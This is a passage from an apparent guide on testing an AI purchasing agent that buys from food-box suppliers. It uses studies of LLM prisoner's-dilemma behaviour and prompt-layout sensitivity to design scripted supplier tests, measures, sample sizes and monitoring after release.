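In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They instructed each copy to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns it could exploit, and stay competitive. They tested these instructions as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph.

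The same researchers analysed the game more fully in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They put GPT-5.2's cooperation at 98% with the paragraph and 23% with the list. They also varied how they described the game (in standard terms, in moral terms or as a matter of risk) and how they showed past rounds (as a table or a narrative, with or without statistics). The largest differences in cooperation, in percentage points, were:

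| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layout of the instructions** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **Description of the game** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| **Format of past rounds** | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Each condition had 30 runs. Chance could explain Gemini's result for the description of the game, and every result in the last row except GPT-5.2's.

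Layout also changed how GPT-5.2 treated a partner that always cooperated. Ye and colleagues found that the model earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Cheating such a partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the model must have cheated in nearly every round with the table and almost never with the paragraph.

The list and table versions give competitiveness its own line, while the paragraph version mentions it in passing, so some of the effect may come from emphasis. The instructions also ask for both a high long-term payoff and exploitation, which conflict. A clear mandate might be less sensitive to layout, but a provider has to test that. The two papers come from the same research group and use the same game, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

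Unless the researchers varied their prompts, each result for language-model agents in the earlier sections describes one model with one prompt. Some effects are large enough to be credible despite this. Gossip, for example, raised cooperation from 0% to 94% or more in several models, a bigger change than any in the table above. Smaller differences, such as the one between Gemini and Claude in how often they defected after exploitation, might disappear or reverse with another prompt layout. *CoopEval* used one standard prompt format, so its ranking of mechanisms might change too. The mathematical results and those from simple simulated agents are unaffected because they involve no prompts.

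### Averages can hide what individual agents do

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used nine openly available models to repeat an experiment earlier done with people. In one version, 625 players were placed on a grid and played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. Levels of cooperation differed widely between models. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off.

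Individual agents resembled individual people much less. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The model's agents averaged 29% with a standard deviation of 7, so they behaved far more alike than people did. After a defection, the agents also reacted to how many neighbours had cooperated, but in the opposite direction to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the figures closer to people's, but the agents still followed different rules from people.

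A provider that uses language models to play the suppliers in its tests may therefore get suppliers that are too similar. Some real suppliers will be more careless, more patient or more dishonest than any simulated one, and the provider can add scripted suppliers to cover those extremes. The provider should also report the spread of results across runs, because an agent with a good average may still do badly for one household in twenty.

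### An acceptance test

For the household's agent, each run could last 52 weekly boxes, with a supplier that follows one of these scripts:

| Supplier | Script | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | Sends a bad box 5% of the time, by accident | Stay, except after very bad luck |
| **Errs once** | Sends one bad box in week 6 and admits it | Deduct the credit and order another $40 box |
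| **Exploits steadily** | Sends a bad box half the time from the first week | Recommend leaving within a few boxes |
| **Defects late** | Sends 40 good boxes, then only bad ones | Recommend leaving after the third bad box |
| **Apologises and repeats** | Sends a bad box every fifth week, each time with an apology and the credit | Notice the pattern and refer it to the household |
| **Returns** | Cheats, loses the customer and comes back under a new name | Link the two names if the company is the same. Otherwise start again with $10 boxes |

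The rules from the earlier sections would fail this test twice. Each good box multiplies the odds that a supplier is an exploiter by about 0.53, so after 40 good boxes the odds are below one in a trillion. Each bad box multiplies them by 10, so if the late defector then sent only bad boxes, the agent wouldn't recommend leaving until after the thirteenth.

The fault is the assumption that a supplier never changes. One remedy is to keep the estimate from falling below 0.004, roughly its value after five good boxes. A third bad box in a row then raises the estimate to about 0.8, above the usual threshold of 0.5, however long the supplier's good record.

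That remedy does not catch the supplier that apologises and repeats. Over each five-week cycle, four good boxes and one bad one multiply the odds by

0.53⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.77

so the supplier looks a little more honest after every cycle, although one box in five is bad. If it cheated every fourth week instead, the odds would grow by about 46% per cycle and reach the threshold in week 24. The agent therefore needs a second check, such as a referral to the household whenever a block of 20 boxes contains at least four bad ones. An honest supplier with a 5% accident rate would trigger that in only about 1.6% of blocks.

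Testing with scripted suppliers alone is not enough. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* found that the change from paragraph to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents and by 75 against a copy of itself. Two other models were also more sensitive to the change against a copy, while DeepSeek was less sensitive. The provider should add runs in which language models play the supplier, including the model behind the purchasing agent.

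### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| **Loss to exploiters** | Dollars lost to a dishonest supplier, including stolen prepayments, compared with an honest one over the same weeks |
| **Wrongful exits** | Share of runs with an honest supplier in which the agent recommends leaving |
| **Rounds to recover** | Boxes between an accident and the return to full orders on the usual terms |
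| **Breaches of mandate** | Every payment, promise or disclosure outside the mandate, including attempts that the payment card blocked |
| **User's assessment** | Share of the agent's decisions that the user would also have made, judged from the log |

Improving one of the first two measures tends to worsen the other. An agent that leaves after any bad box loses little to exploiters, but over 52 boxes it also leaves 93% of honest suppliers. If it waits for two bad boxes in a row, it leaves only about 11% of them but loses more to exploiters. The provider should therefore always report both measures. The provider can also use these two rules to check the test program. If the program does not give figures close to 93% and 11% for them, it has a bug.

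An answer that the program can't read needs its own category. Ye and colleagues counted an unreadable answer as a defection after one retry, which is reasonable in a game with two moves. In a purchasing test, that rule would confuse formatting faults with dishonesty, and the two need different fixes.

The user's assessment covers problems that the other measures miss, such as a week of meals that nobody at home wanted to eat. Users should judge each decision before they learn how it turned out, so that they don't mistake bad luck for a bad decision. But their assessment cannot replace the financial measures.

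### How many runs are enough

The exit rule recommends leaving an honest supplier whose very first box is bad, which happens 5% of the time. The wrongful-exit rate will therefore be at least about 5%. To measure a rate p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, the provider needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

independent runs. For a rate near 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456.2

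or 457 runs. A margin of 1 point would take 1,825. With 30 runs, as in the two studies of layout, the margin would be about 8 points, which is enough to detect a shift of 75 points but useless for a rate of 5%. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and accordingly draw their conclusions from totals across many combinations.

The runs have to be independent. A total of 457 boxes from one supplier counts as one run, and 457 repeats of the same script with the same accidents in the same weeks provide little more evidence than one run. The provider should vary the timing of accidents, the products, the prices and the wording of the supplier's messages between runs.

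Detecting rare failures takes more runs. If the agent breaches its mandate in none of 457 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7% at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 70 of 10,000 households would have a breach in a year, which is a good reason to keep the spending limits in the payment card as well.

With 457 runs of 52 boxes, the agent handles nearly 24,000 orders for the honest script alone. The provider can save money by testing the parts separately. The code that compares the estimate with the threshold doesn't need a language model, so the provider can run it millions of times. It can then use the expensive runs to test whether the model reads the evidence correctly and writes clear messages.

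The household's mandate is a table, so the provider should also test it as a paragraph and as a list. Each layout needs its own 457 runs. Ye and colleagues recommend fixing the claim, the variations and the standard for success before anyone sees the results. The claim might be that the agent wrongly leaves at most 8% of honest suppliers in any of the three layouts. If the agent passes with the table but fails with the list, the provider should either fix the weakness or release the agent only with the layout that passed and make sure nobody changes that layout.

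### After release

Real relationships are harder to score, because nobody knows for certain which suppliers were honest. The provider can still track how often agents recommend leaving a supplier, households reject that advice, arbiters overturn complaints, and payment cards decline charges. It should also watch for many exits from one supplier on the same day.

The provider can estimate wrongful exits directly by asking a random sample of households that are about to leave a supplier to place one more $10 order, paying only after inspection. If most of those boxes are good, the agent is probably giving up on suppliers too early. Households should be free to refuse, and the sample should exclude anyone who is leaving over a safety problem.

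Because a rented model can change without notice, the provider should also repeat a small test on a schedule. Suppose it runs the honest script 100 times a week and expects five wrongful exits. Ten or more would happen by chance in fewer than 3% of weeks, so ten is a reasonable threshold for investigating. That threshold would cause one or two false alarms a year.

The provider should repeat the full test before it releases any of these changes:

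- a new model, a new version of the same model, or a different reasoning or randomness setting
- new instructions, including a new layout of the same words
- a different way of storing or summarising past dealings
- new tools or wider authority to spend, promise or disclose

A model with small modifications counts as a new version. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested modified copies of two Llama models, and the copies cooperated at different rates from the originals.

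The agent's old test results also no longer apply if most suppliers move to a new model, or if honest suppliers begin to have accidents in 15% of dealings. The provider should then update the scripts and starting figures and run the test again. Households should stay on the old version until an updated agent passes. If the company behind the model has already withdrawn that version, the new agent should place only small orders, with payment after inspection.
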